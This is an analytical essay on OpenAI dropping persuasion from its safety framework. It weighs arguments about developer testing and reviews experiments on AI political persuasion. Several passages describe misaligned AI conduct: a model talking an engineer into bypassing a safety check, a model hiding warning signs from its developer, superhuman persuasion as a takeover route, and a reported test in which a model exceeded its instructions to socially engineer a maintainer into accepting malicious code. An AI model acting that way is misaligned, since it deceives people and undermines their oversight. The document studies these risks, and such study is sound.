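- The skill that helps a model manipulate people also helps it teach, give health advice and assist lawful campaigns.
- A developer cannot remove or block that skill without losing those uses.
- A threshold for persuasion would therefore either do nothing or make the model worse.

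Persuasion by AI can be beneficial. As Goldman and Kahn mention, researchers at Cornell and MIT found that conversations with a chatbot led people to question conspiracy theories they believed. A model too weak to persuade anyone could not have done this.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) shows that removing an ability can make a model less useful, even in narrower fields. Developers can filter dangerous material out of the training data, but much scientific knowledge has both good and bad uses, and removing all of it would severely degrade the model. The ability may also come back, because a model can combine harmless facts into something harmful. Developers can instead train a model to refuse, but an overly cautious model also declines legitimate requests, such as medical questions.

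Persuasion is probably a harder case. Instructions for growing a pathogen make up a small part of human writing, so a filter might find them, but advertisements, sermons, court judgments and letters between friends all contain persuasion. Refusals are also hard to target. Suppose a public health agency asks a model for its most convincing case for a vaccine, and an activist asks for the same against it. Both requests require the same skill, and a model that refused both would deprive the agency of help without stopping an activist who can write the argument without it.

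This is a good argument against requiring highly persuasive models to refuse to persuade. It is a weaker argument against having a threshold, because OpenAI does not limit safeguards to refusals and writes in its framework that "reducing risk generally does not require reducing capability". If a model scored high for persuasion, OpenAI could, for example, assign more investigators to look for influence operations, or check the identity of customers who want to generate political messages in bulk. Teachers and doctors could go on using the model as before.

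Some narrower refusals may also be workable. *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025) tests whether models attempt persuasion, refuse, or reply without trying to persuade on topics that include conspiracy theories and plainly harmful acts. A developer could use such a test to train a model not to argue for acts that almost everyone considers wrong, without restricting its other persuasive uses. This training would not address requests that look innocent, as in the phishing example.

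### Argument 4: society's defences protect against every model

- People who want to manipulate others can use any of several companies' models, or none.
- A safeguard at one company protects only against people using that company's models, whereas an alert public and sound institutions protect against all manipulators.
- Money and attention are limited.
- Developers should therefore put their effort into society's defences rather than into testing their own models.

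Narayanan and Kapoor again give the example of phishing, where email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses block a fraudulent message whether a person or a model wrote it. Companies have been improving these tools for a couple of decades. OpenAI's framework acknowledges that a single company's safeguards are weaker in this respect, since they can reduce the total risk only so far if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable protection.

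OpenAI has since made resilience one of its five guiding principles. In its public policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) supports teaching AI literacy in schools and requiring AI tools to put provenance signals, which record where content came from, in the images, audio and video they produce. It also favours bans on intentionally distributing AI-generated content to mislead voters, and disclosure rules for some political advertising. The OpenAI Foundation's *Resilience in the age of AI* describes the change of mind behind this. OpenAI's early team believed that a good outcome depended primarily on aligning the technology, but the foundation now considers alignment only part of the task, alongside independent research, public infrastructure and coordination across the industry.

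The case is weaker because developers can both test for a danger and build resilience to it. OpenAI does both for other dangers. Its framework requires safeguards and also commits the company to contribute to better cyberdefence when a model reaches the High threshold for cyberattacks, and to pandemic preparedness when one reaches the Critical threshold for biological weapons. One company cannot control these risks alone either, but OpenAI still measures its own models for them.

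The other defenders also need advance warning of what new models can do. In *Frontier Mitigations*, the Frontier Model Forum lists ways developers can help governments and civil society defend themselves, including information sharing and early warning systems. If a developer hasn't measured how persuasive its new model is, it can give them less warning. Independent researchers can run their own tests, but usually only after release.

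Mowshowitz agrees that society should deal with many effects of moderately persuasive models, but he does not think it could cope with a model that can convince almost anyone of anything, even with advance notice. Some people and societies are also less resilient than others. Courtney Radsch, a technology policy researcher at Brookings and other institutions, told Goldman and Kahn that persuasion may be especially dangerous to children, to people who know little about AI, and in authoritarian states. In an authoritarian state, the government that would have to organise the defences may itself be using the model to manipulate people.

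### Argument 5: a company should not decide which persuasion is dangerous

- A threshold for dangerous political persuasion requires a judgment about which political influence is legitimate.
- A private company has no mandate to make that judgment for an electorate, still less for many countries at once.
- Developers should therefore leave the question to laws and public institutions.

OpenAI has not used this argument to justify the removal, but several parts of it appear elsewhere. According to the Frontier Model Forum, countries generally recognise the risks that belong in safety frameworks, and international law already covers some of them. Almost every government agrees that a nerve agent is dangerous. The Forum notes that culture may shape how people see other AI risks. Political persuasion is a clear example, because a campaign that one government calls foreign interference may be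 ordinary opposition politics to the people running it.

Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, a policy research institute, told Goldman and Kahn that the persuasive power of AI in politics was "still a contested issue". He thought OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators, or for its own usage rules. OpenAI has written that the leading laboratories largely set their own rules for managing frontier risks, and it has called for democratically accountable standards.

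If OpenAI tested its new model three weeks before an election, found it extremely persuasive and limited political use to organisations it trusted, it would have to decide whether a small party or a protest movement qualified. OpenAI also lobbies governments about AI laws, and some of the candidates affected would have views on how to regulate the company.

But OpenAI already makes political judgments of this kind. To enforce the policies that replaced its persuasion category, its staff must decide what counts as lobbying and which campaigns are deceptive enough to shut down. Testing how far a model can shift opinions on a range of topics requires fewer such judgments, because the testers have to choose the topics but don't have to decide which side deserves to win.

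OpenAI accepts that companies should look for manipulation in advance in one area, the protection of teenagers. Its policy agenda supports laws that would require companies to regularly assess foreseeable risks to teenagers and put safeguards in place before harm occurs, and it includes protection from manipulative or deceptive interactions. The same rules need not apply to adults, who have a stronger claim to hear whatever arguments they choose. But the concern about legitimacy is mostly about who should set a threshold and decide what happens when a model crosses it. A legislature or regulator could do both and still require the developer to run the test.

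### Accepting the removal while worrying about deception

In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025), Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety policies, called OpenAI "very untrustworthy on AI safety", but dropping persuasion still seemed right to him. He thought OpenAI had focused on models changing people's views, which did not worry him much, but he was somewhat worried about models' ability to manipulate and deceive.

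He gave no detailed reason, but his comments on other risks suggest one. He considered the misuse of biological and cyber capabilities relatively low-stakes when a company keeps control of its model. He thought people would probably notice small-scale misuse before anyone attempted it at scale, and the company could then withdraw the model. The same may be true of political persuasion, if someone detects the early campaigns. A model that deceives its own developer is different, because it could hide the warning signs.

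This suggests a narrower omission than the one OpenAI's critics usually have in mind. A developer could stop testing how well a model sways the public and still test whether it can mislead the people who use or oversee it. OpenAI's framework does part of this by keeping deception under Undermining Safeguards.

But the two abilities are hard to separate. *It's the Thought that Counts* describes a commonly discussed route to losing control of an AI system, in which the system persuades people to disable or bypass its controls. It might do this without lying. For example, it could use only true statements to convince an engineer that a safety check was slowing down urgent medical research, and leave out the reason for the check. A test that looked only for false statements would miss this, but a test of persuasion might catch it. Mowshowitz adds that a model at OpenAI's old "critical" level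 could presumably persuade people that it was not at that level.

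## The case for testing it regardless

Critics of the omission mostly accept that laws, platforms and schools must do much of the work of countering manipulation, but they disagree with OpenAI about the developer's role. Six arguments support testing by the developer anyway, some from published criticism and some from OpenAI's own documents.

### Argument 1: needing help from others does not make the test unnecessary

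- Governments, platforms and the public must supply many of the remedies for manipulation.
- This makes a test by the developer unnecessary only if no result would change anyone's decision.
- Some results would change decisions.
- The developer should therefore test, even though it cannot supply every remedy.

In its 2026 governance framework, OpenAI claims that monitoring and similar measures best address many manipulation risks. It then skips the second premise and concludes that these measures should do so "rather than model evaluations before deployment". But finding a danger is a separate job from fixing it. A water company cannot treat cholera patients, yet it tests its water so that households know whether to boil it and hospitals know what to expect.

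If OpenAI found that a new model was no more persuasive than the last one, it could release the model with the same monitoring as before. If the model turned out to be far better at changing minds over long conversations, OpenAI might not be able to solve the problem alone, but it could delay the features that let a chatbot remember a user for months, or warn election authorities before the launch.

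Test results have already changed how OpenAI handles the risk of cyberattacks. The company required stronger protections for Astra after its evaluations put the model at the Critical threshold.

Developers can also use the results of manipulation tests to change a model. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* reports that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, when prompted, produced empathetic and coercive arguments for joining ISIS. A developer that saw this before release could train the model to refuse. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) tests ten newly released models and proposes a training method in response to the persuasion risks. The method mainly teaches models to resist persuasion, so it protects the public only indirectly.

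In its governance framework, OpenAI promises not to release a model whose remaining risks exceed acceptable levels, and to document why it considers them acceptable. But it has no tiers or risk estimate for manipulation, so it seems to have nothing to compare with the acceptable level.

A defender of the omission could argue that current tests are too crude to act on. A test that cannot distinguish a dangerous model from a harmless one wastes time and may give false comfort. This would be a serious reply, but OpenAI would have to show that the tests are that crude, and the need for help from society does not show it.

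### Argument 2: before release, only the developer can look

- Governments, platforms and schools can prepare better for a new model if they know what it can do.
- Before release, only the developer and the testers it admits can examine the model.
- If they do not test for manipulation, everyone else has to prepare without that information.

The developer keeps part of its advantage after release. OpenAI can test a version of the model with almost no refusals, whereas an outside researcher usually has only the public version. If that version refuses to write a deceptive political message, the researcher cannot easily tell whether the model lacks the skill or has it but refuses to use it. The difference matters because attackers sometimes get past refusals.

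Dropping persuasion as a Tracked Category also reduced what outsiders can expect to learn about it. OpenAI's framework provides for independent evaluation of Tracked Categories, but only where the company decides that a release warrants it and the testing is feasible. OpenAI also commits to publishing its capability evaluations for those categories. Neither provision now covers persuasion. The practical loss may be smaller than this suggests, because the 2023 framework also promised independent third-party audits of the results, and OpenAI ignored that commitment, according to Stein-Perlman in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*.

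OpenAI has since given some outsiders closer access. In November 2026 it announced, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. The arrangement shows that a developer can let independent groups work inside the company, but such assessments depend heavily on whom the developer admits and what it lets them examine.

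Monitoring after release would only partly make up for not testing a model for manipulation beforehand. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) points out that people review few of the many conversations users have with AI, and that a long conversation can change someone's mind in steps too small to notice. It concludes that a precautionary approach is necessary. Automated monitors can read far more conversations than people can, and a test before release could reveal which tactics the monitors should look for.

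Specialists also lack information. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) judges that people understand AI's persuasive abilities much less well than its abilities in cybersecurity or mathematics. More testing by developers would not remove all of this uncertainty, but only developers could reduce it before a model reaches the public.

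One reply is that the test results might not help much. If volunteers changed their opinions by a few points after talking to a chatbot, an election authority would still not know which false story to expect, or from whom. It might learn more from the first real campaign, if someone noticed it in time.

Testing a model without its refusals can also be dangerous. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models that broke into Hugging Face were running with reduced safeguards so that the company could test their full hacking ability. A comparable test of manipulation would expose human volunteers to the model. Researchers can limit the harm by choosing trivial topics and explaining the experiment afterwards, but the results are then weaker evidence about dangerous topics. These risks are a reason to design the tests carefully, and perhaps to skip some of them.

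### Argument 3: OpenAI tests for other dangers that need public remedies

- Society must supply many of the remedies for biological weapons and cyberattacks.
- OpenAI tests its models for these dangers anyway.
- Manipulation does not differ from them in a way that justifies leaving it out.
- OpenAI should therefore test for manipulation too.

OpenAI combines testing with policy work for both dangers, as its commitments on cyberdefence and pandemic preparedness show. After the Hugging Face incident, it went further on cyberattacks, asking governments to require stronger security from developers and users and to strengthen public institutions that evaluate models before deployment. It also wants to equip defenders before dangerous hacking abilities spread widely. OpenAI therefore treats the need for public action on cyberattacks as a reason for more testing before release.

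OpenAI's treatment of nuclear weapons is harder to reconcile with its decision to leave out persuasion. Governments provide most of the protection against nuclear weapons, and anyone trying to build a bomb faces legal controls and large physical obstacles. OpenAI still kept nuclear and radiological risks as a Research Category and committed to strengthening safeguards, in consultation with the US government, if a model showed a relevant ability. It did not make persuasion a Research Category, even though it can study persuasion without classified information.

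OpenAI also handles uncertainty about manipulation differently from uncertainty about other risks. With other risks, uncertainty has sometimes led to more caution. OpenAI writes in its governance framework that it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out. With manipulation, OpenAI cites the early state of the field to explain why it has no settled approach.

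Some other developers include social harms in their frameworks. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a minority of frameworks cover unlawful discrimination at scale or child sexual exploitation. Courts, police and schools also have responsibility for dealing with both, but these developers evidently did not see that as a reason to leave them out.

The argument depends on its third premise, and manipulation might differ in kind in several ways. For example, society may already be better defended against it. OpenAI describes the worst biological threats as having "few available societal safeguards", which suggests a principle of testing where public defences are weak. But OpenAI also tests for cyberattack capabilities, even though society has extensive defences against cyberattacks, including software updates and specialist response teams.

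Persuasion has both good and bad uses, but that doesn't distinguish it from finding flaws in software, which defenders need to do before attackers can exploit them. OpenAI recognises both uses of cyber capability and still measures it.

The most important difference may be that persuasion works through a person's own judgment. A voter can reject an argument, whereas a virus infects people whatever they think of it. Simon (2026) separates persuasion from manipulation on these grounds in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*. The distinction gives a company good reason not to treat every convincing argument as a hazard, but much less reason to ignore manipulation, which interferes with the judgment that is supposed to protect the listener. It also suggests that developers should test for manipulative tactics as well as measure how far people change their minds.

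OpenAI's best reply is that persuasion is harder to measure than hacking. A cybersecurity test shows whether the model got into the system, while the result of a persuasion test depends on the volunteers, the topic and what the volunteers already believed. If persuasion scores do not track real harm, OpenAI could test for hacking and leave out persuasion without being inconsistent.

### Argument 4: OpenAI dropped the category as models were improving

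- A warning is most useful while an ability is approaching a dangerous level.
- Models were becoming more persuasive when OpenAI dropped the category, and they have improved since.
- The removal therefore took away a warning when it was becoming more useful.

OpenAI said in its 2023 framework that it graded each risk so that it could "get in front of escalating threats". Two months before OpenAI published the framework, its chief executive, Sam Altman, predicted that AI would become superhuman at persuasion well before general intelligence (Tadepalli, 2026, *Where is all the AI persuasion?*). After the removal, Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Goldman and Kahn that it would be a troubling trend if companies gave risks less priority just as AI systems were "inching up" on them.

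OpenAI's own scores support this argument only modestly. When the company compared its models with human writers on a debating forum, GPT-4o reached roughly the 78th percentile, according to Linch, and deep research later reached the 80th to 90th. The rise was small, and the test left limited room for further improvement. Stronger evidence came after the removal, when models outperformed champion debaters in 2026 experiments.

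Mowshowitz mainly objects that OpenAI's approach may postpone action until it is too late. He thinks a preparedness framework exists to track risks long before they become problems. He had considered the persuasion category a strength of the first framework, particularly because other companies lacked it. He also regrets the loss of the low and medium ratings, which let outsiders see where a model stood on a scale and ask how far it was from danger.

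He thinks OpenAI is judging persuasion by its current form, which is ordinary and mostly reversible, and he thinks that will change. He would not let OpenAI pass the responsibility to society, even at the old "high" level. He argues that the difficulty of measuring a risk does not make it go away. For immature risk categories in general, he wants OpenAI to judge from whatever evidence it has, and to treat a model as high-risk if it suspects the model may have reached that level.

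This would make a category workable before good tests exist, but a cautious company might restrict a useful model on little more than suspicion. Mowshowitz's argument also holds only if there is some reason to expect persuasion to become much more powerful than it is today.

Linch (2026), in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, a second article for Forethought, tries to give one. The argument has five steps:

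1. AI systems are already well within the human range at persuasion, which Linch defines broadly enough to include manipulation, deception and the building of relationships.
2. They could significantly exceed the best human persuaders, and are reasonably likely to do so soon.
3. Superhuman persuasion would play a key part in many of the earliest and most probable ways in which AI systems could take control from people.
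4. It could be catastrophic even without a takeover, for example by spreading false beliefs or fixing people in preferences that they would have abandoned after better reflection.
5. People should therefore do much more to reduce and counteract the danger.

The second step claims less than it may seem to, because by "superhuman" Linch means clearly better than the best people in several important respects, such as a system that surpassed Bill Clinton at politics and Zhou Enlai at diplomacy. It would not need to hypnotise anyone or win every argument. This threshold is lower than OpenAI's old "critical" level. A model could become dangerous well before it reached the "critical" level, and without regular tests its developer might not know how close it was.

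Since writing most of the article, Linch has come to think that superhuman persuasion is somewhat less likely to arrive before fully automated research. In a note at the top, Linch attributes this change to new evidence about how fast AI is speeding up AI research. Linch also leans towards pausing AI as the greater priority, but still stands by much of the analysis.

The strongest evidence against alarm is that AI's success at persuasion in experiments has not carried over to ordinary life. Tadepalli looks for signs of AI persuasion in the real world and finds none, and Simon argues that gaining meaningful influence may be harder than acquiring the ability to persuade. Linch accepts much of this, and rates current systems as more persuasive than ordinary people but less persuasive than professionals in real settings, although they do better in the laboratory. If persuasion scores keep rising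 without any visible harm, they may be a poor warning of danger.

But the absence of harm so far is weak evidence about an unreleased model. OpenAI similarly says in a footnote to its framework that past releases provide important evidence about existing risks, but that new and severe risks may require significant safeguards before any harm has happened.

### Argument 5: persuasion can add to other dangers

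Persuasive ability can increase other risks, for example by weakening human oversight of AI systems, so a developer that does not measure it may underestimate those risks too. OpenAI can reply that it already studies deception and social engineering under other headings, but these cover only part of persuasive ability.

### Argument 6: the developer has a commercial interest in the answer

- A developer earns money from products that people find persuasive and engaging.
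- A test for manipulation could delay such a product or make it less attractive.
- Nobody should be the sole judge of a question in which they have a financial interest.
- A developer should therefore not decide alone that manipulation needs no test.

Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, wondered in an email to Goldman and Kahn whether OpenAI was "simply focused on chasing revenues". He offered no evidence of the company's motive, but the case for testing does not require any, because a conflict of interest is a concern whatever the motive. A judge, for example, steps aside from a case about her brother's business even if she is certain she could decide it fairly.

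The conflict is stronger for manipulation than for some other risks. Few customers choose a chatbot for its knowledge of dangerous pathogens, but many like one that is warm, attentive and convincing. Those qualities can become flattery and encourage emotional dependence. A company that tests for manipulation may therefore find a problem in something its customers enjoy.

A category can also force a company to pause training, as happened at OpenAI in August 2026. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) described the company's tighter controls as a sign of the growing cost of developing frontier AI. The pauses cannot explain why OpenAI dropped its persuasion category more than a year earlier, but they do show why a company might hesitate to restore a category that could stop its work again.

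OpenAI's internal checks leave the final decision with people who share this interest. Its leaders can act without the Safety Advisory Group's participation. A board committee can overrule them, but Mowshowitz does not expect the framework to restrain them in practice, and he points out that they can also revise it.

Other developers have similar weaknesses. The research group SaferAI scored twelve companies' frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Seven received zero for involving internal auditors, and the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was also zero. In other high-risk industries, these roles help stop commercial pressure from overriding safety. SaferAI scored only what the companies wrote in their frameworks, so some may have better checks than their scores suggest.

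OpenAI allows itself to relax its safeguards in a Tracked Category if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protections. It must announce the change, remain more protective than the rival, and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. The critic Gary Marcus told Goldman and Kahn that this kind of provision was a sign of a coming race to the bottom. The framework requires no safeguards for persuasion, so even these limits don't apply to it.

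However, a commercial interest does not show that the decision was wrong. OpenAI also profits from models good at programming, yet it gave Astra a Critical rating for cyberattacks. Google DeepMind added a manipulation category even though it sells chatbots too. Either company could lose customers in a public scandal over manipulation, which gives them some reason to look for problems early.

The argument also raises doubts about the remedy critics usually propose, an in-house manipulation test. If a developer's interest makes it a poor judge of whether to test, that interest could also affect how it designs the test and interprets the result. An independent body could review the developer's reasons for leaving manipulation out, and check the test if the developer ran one.

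## How much harm AI persuasion can do

OpenAI dropped persuasion because it did not meet the company's definition of severe harm, but critics expect it to become dangerous as models improve. Experiments can settle part of this disagreement. Researchers have measured how much a conversation with a model changes people's opinions, how long the change lasts, and whether skilled people can be as persuasive. They know much less about how many people would have such a conversation outside an experiment, which heavily affects the scale of any political harm.

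### What one conversation can change

The largest experiments come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 language models, which argued for a position the researchers had chosen in advance. The experiments covered 707 issues. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average, and the researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. (The 2025 preprint counts 76,977 participants and later accounts about 42,300, perhaps because some people took part more than once.)

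The average shift was 9.4 points. Simon compares a change of about that size to entering a bar mildly opposed to beer and leaving lukewarm about it. A conversation with a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model.

AISI studied what makes a model persuasive and found that two common fears were exaggerated. Training a model with ten times as much computing power added only about 1.6 points to its persuasive effect, and tailoring the argument to the participant's views and background added less than half a point. Telling the model to supply plenty of facts and evidence worked better. It produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was simply told to be persuasive.

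The training that developers give a model after it has learned from its main body of text also had a large effect on persuasiveness. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in this later training were 3.5 points apart, more than the gain the researchers predicted from a hundredfold increase in computing power. The more persuasive version dated from 27 March 2025, 19 days before OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework. Hackenburg and colleagues published the difference in July. A routine update can therefore make a product noticeably more persuasive, and a developer that doesn't test for persuasion may not find out.

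Outsiders can make models more persuasive too. The researchers trained a separate model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would change a participant's mind most, and had the chatbot send that one. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, about the same as the older GPT-4o. No test or safeguard at OpenAI would apply to someone running such a model on their own computer.

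The researchers estimated that a model combining the most effective features could move opinion by 15.9 points, or by 26.5 points among people who had initially disagreed. In those conversations, about 30% of the model's factual claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. The false claims do not seem to have caused the persuasion, because telling one model to make up information did not make it more persuasive. More likely, the models made more mistakes because they made so many claims.

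### Models against champion debaters and canvassers

A campaign can already hire people to persuade voters, so a model adds to the danger mainly if it is better or cheaper than they are. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants, who did not know whether they were talking to a person or a model. The first three measured opinions on ten British policy questions and used a control group that chatted with an AI about something non-political. In most groups of human persuaders, the best could win up to £1,000.

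| Human persuaders | Preparation | Shift they produced | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | None | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | About 3 hours of practice | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| 56 elite debaters, including 4 world champions | Chose the issues; about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

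Of the participants who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to a model, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person.

The researchers then invited the debaters back for two four-hour coaching sessions, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. Afterwards, the debaters made about 50% more factual claims, but their persuasiveness barely improved.

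Slowing the AI down made much more difference. It normally wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When held to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the AI did no better than the coached debaters. Its advantage therefore seems to come largely from how much information it can deliver in a few minutes. Text chat favours the AI for this reason, and a canvasser might do better on a doorstep.

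Whether participants felt that a persuader had lied to them was almost unrelated to how much of the persuader's information was inaccurate.

The fourth experiment tested whether persuasion would change people's actions as well as their opinions. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to a model or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, the model increased donations by 21 pence per person and the canvassers by about 7 pence. Linch objects that people may treat a few pence very differently from a serious donation.

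*AI Now Out-Persuades Champion Debaters and Professional Fundraisers* (Faisal, 2026) describes an AISI study of 14,779 British adults in which a conversation of about ten minutes raised the share who signed a real petition from about 21% to 40%. Signing a petition is a small commitment, but it is closer to what a political campaign wants than a rating on a scale.

### How quickly the effect fades

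Most of the change in opinion disappears within months. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after one month. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their 2026 participants again after a median of ten months for the two largest opinion experiments and five months for the third. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, or about 14% of the original. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, nor was any effect on donations after four and a half months.

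A campaign could work around this by holding its conversations shortly before the vote or by repeating them. Repetition might maintain or even strengthen the effect, but these experiments don't show whether it would.

### Eight weeks of covert influence

People in these experiments agreed to discuss politics for several minutes, which chatbot users may seldom do in ordinary life. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this by building a chatbot with the features of a commercial one and recruiting registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it.

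Researchers randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups after four weeks of normal chatbot use. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject arose naturally. The other two groups used an unaltered chatbot, and at the end one of them also had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

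When the researchers treated a question about a $1,500 monthly payment as a yes-or-no vote, eight weeks of covert argument moved support by about 1 percentage point, while a single open conversation moved it by 21 points. The 1-point shift can't be distinguished from zero (plausible range −1.6 to 3.7 points). A more sensitive measure based on three questions did detect a small covert effect, about a tenth the size of the open conversation's effect.

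The covert chatbot mentioned basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of users in the group never saw the topic mentioned. Exposure would have been even lower if the researchers had not added economic news and suggested topics partway through. Low exposure explains only part of the result. The researchers estimated that even among people who received the covert arguments, the effect was about a fifth as large as that of the open conversation. A passing remark in a chat about household budgets may be less persuasive than a sustained argument.

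Timing probably also explains some of the difference. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately afterwards, when it was strongest, whereas many users had seen the covert arguments days or weeks earlier. The covert effect was about three times as large among people whose chats had offered an opening for the topic within the last day. This comparison is only suggestive, because the two groups may have differed in other ways.

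Users also rated the covert chatbot as more biased than the ordinary one and were less willing to keep using it or recommend it. A company that manipulated its users might therefore lose some of them, especially if the manipulation were stronger.

Velez and colleagues give reasons why the real danger could be smaller or larger than they found. They chose a subject on which few Americans have firm views, and they expect weaker effects in a prominent election. But they changed only the chatbot's instructions, while a developer could train a model to persuade. Their participants also knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasive material.

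### Attention, opponents and persistent agents

Evidence from the 2026 US midterm elections also suggests that attention is hard to get. Tadepalli reports that when one campaign used AI chatbots to text voters, only 1.7% of those it targeted replied. Of those who replied, 10% to 20% stayed engaged for an hour or more. The cost of getting attention also removes much of the saving from using AI. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that a model can persuade a voter for $48 to $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 by traditional methods.

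Participants in these experiments also heard only one persuader, whereas voters hear opposing arguments from rival campaigns, friends and news organisations. If two campaigns used equally persuasive models, much of the effect might cancel out. But as Hackenburg and colleagues point out in their 2026 paper, a company supplying the models could still favour one side by deciding which positions its models will argue for.

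The experiments also don't test what an AI agent could do over several weeks if it chose its own targets and methods. AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), a review of two years of studies with more than 80,000 participants, describes an incident from the institute's own testing. A model trying to solve a cybersecurity challenge went beyond its instructions and used social engineering to try to get a real person, the maintainer of an open-source project, to accept malicious code. The model needed to persuade only the maintainer, rather than millions of voters.

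AI may also get people's attention through long relationships. Gausen (2025), an AISI researcher, reported in the talk *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* that people sought more companionship from AI over time while enjoying it less. A chatbot that people keep returning to would have many more chances to influence them than a canvasser who texts a stranger. However, the finding is about attachment and doesn't show that AI companions can change how people vote.

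According to Faisal, AISI accepts that most of its evidence comes from paid adults who agreed to take part. Such studies show what models can do under test conditions, but not how often anyone uses them to persuade people.

### Whether laboratory results carry over to the world

In an October 2026 article for Forethought, Linch concludes that although AI persuades better than professionals in the laboratory, it probably does not do so in the real world. Linch gives more weight to the scarcity of visible effects than to a limited set of experiments, in which models perform narrow tasks under contrived conditions. Persuading a volunteer in ten minutes is only a small part of what diplomats, salespeople or party organisers do.

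In the December article, Linch adds evidence from the labour market. If models were as good as professionals at most persuasive work, people in those jobs would probably use them as heavily as software engineers do, but their use seems ordinary for office work. This is a sensible check, although habits and legal worries can also delay adoption of a tool that works well.

Laboratory studies can also underestimate what models can do. Linch cites an experiment in which researchers in Zurich secretly used GPT-4o to post arguments on a Reddit debating forum. The model's accounts changed people's minds more often than about 98% of human users did, a much higher rank than GPT-4o reached in OpenAI's own test, although the two measures aren't directly comparable. The accounts also used false identities, including those of a rape victim and a trauma counsellor. Ethical rules would normally prevent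 researchers from testing such tactics, but a manipulator would have no reason to avoid them.

The best reply to the October argument is that today's obstacles may not hold back future systems. Linch counts winning attention and building relationships as persuasive skills. If models improve at these, they will overcome the main obstacle that makes current laboratory results a poor guide to real life. Some of the worst outcomes might also require changing very few people's minds. A coup, for example, could succeed if each general came to believe that all the others supported it.

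This reply shows that the danger could grow, but it gives little indication of how fast. The experiments track short conversations, in which models are already very good, and barely measure the skills that work over longer periods and would matter more. People who expect those skills to improve as quickly as programming has will see the current lack of harm as temporary, while those who think trust and attention depend mainly on how people live, rather than on how clever the persuader is, will expect it to last.

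### An illustrative calculation

A simple calculation can show how these findings might combine in an election:

**shift in the population = share of voters reached × effect per person × share of the effect that persists**

The numbers below are illustrative and do not describe a real election. The low case uses the 1.7% of voters who replied to the campaign's chatbot, the average effect from the 2025 experiments, and the share of the effect that remained at the 2026 follow-up. In the high case, a popular assistant openly argues for one candidate in long conversations with an assumed 30% of voters. This case uses the estimated maximum effect from 2025 and roughly the share of the effect that remained after one month.

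| | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Share of voters reached | 1.7% | 30% |
| Effect per person | 9.4 points | 15.9 points |
| Share that persists | 14% | 40% |
| Shift in the population | 0.02 points | 1.9 points |

Both cases treat a point on an opinion scale as a percentage point of votes. This probably overstates the AI's effect, since most people hold firmer views about candidates than about the policies in these experiments. Both also leave out anything the other side does in response.

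Suppose 5 million people vote in a race between two candidates, and the winner would otherwise lead by half a percentage point, or 25,000 votes. Each person who switches sides changes the margin by two votes. In the low case, about 1,100 people switch, which changes the margin by 2,200 votes and does not change the result. In the high case, about 95,000 people switch, which changes the margin by 190,000 votes, more than seven times the original lead.

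The high-case result is about 85 times the low-case result, mostly because of reach. The share of voters reached differs by a factor of almost 18, the share of the effect that persists by a factor of about 3, and the effect per person by a factor of less than 2. A persuasion test before release would measure only the effect per person, which varies least here. This gives some support to OpenAI's preference for monitoring, since developers can observe reach only after release. However, a developer partly controls reach through its product decisions, and the effect per person could grow with each new model.

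The eight-week experiment provides a rough check. Its estimate of 1 percentage point already accounts for some fading and for users who never encountered the covert arguments. If an assistant used by 30% of voters had the same effect, 0.3% of the electorate, or 15,000 people, would switch. That would change the margin by 30,000 votes, just enough to reverse the result. This isn't a forecast, because the true effect could be zero or several times larger. But Velez and colleagues also say that effects of this size could matter in a close election.

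### Whether political harm counts as severe

Even if covert influence changed who won an election, the outcome would probably not meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which covers deaths, grave injuries and economic losses. The new government might start a war or ruin the economy, but it would be very hard to show that the other candidate would have done better.

The definition has some advantages here. It lets a company compare different kinds of danger on one scale without requiring it to decide which candidate deserved to win. An election result is also easier to reverse than an epidemic, because voters usually get another chance within a few years.

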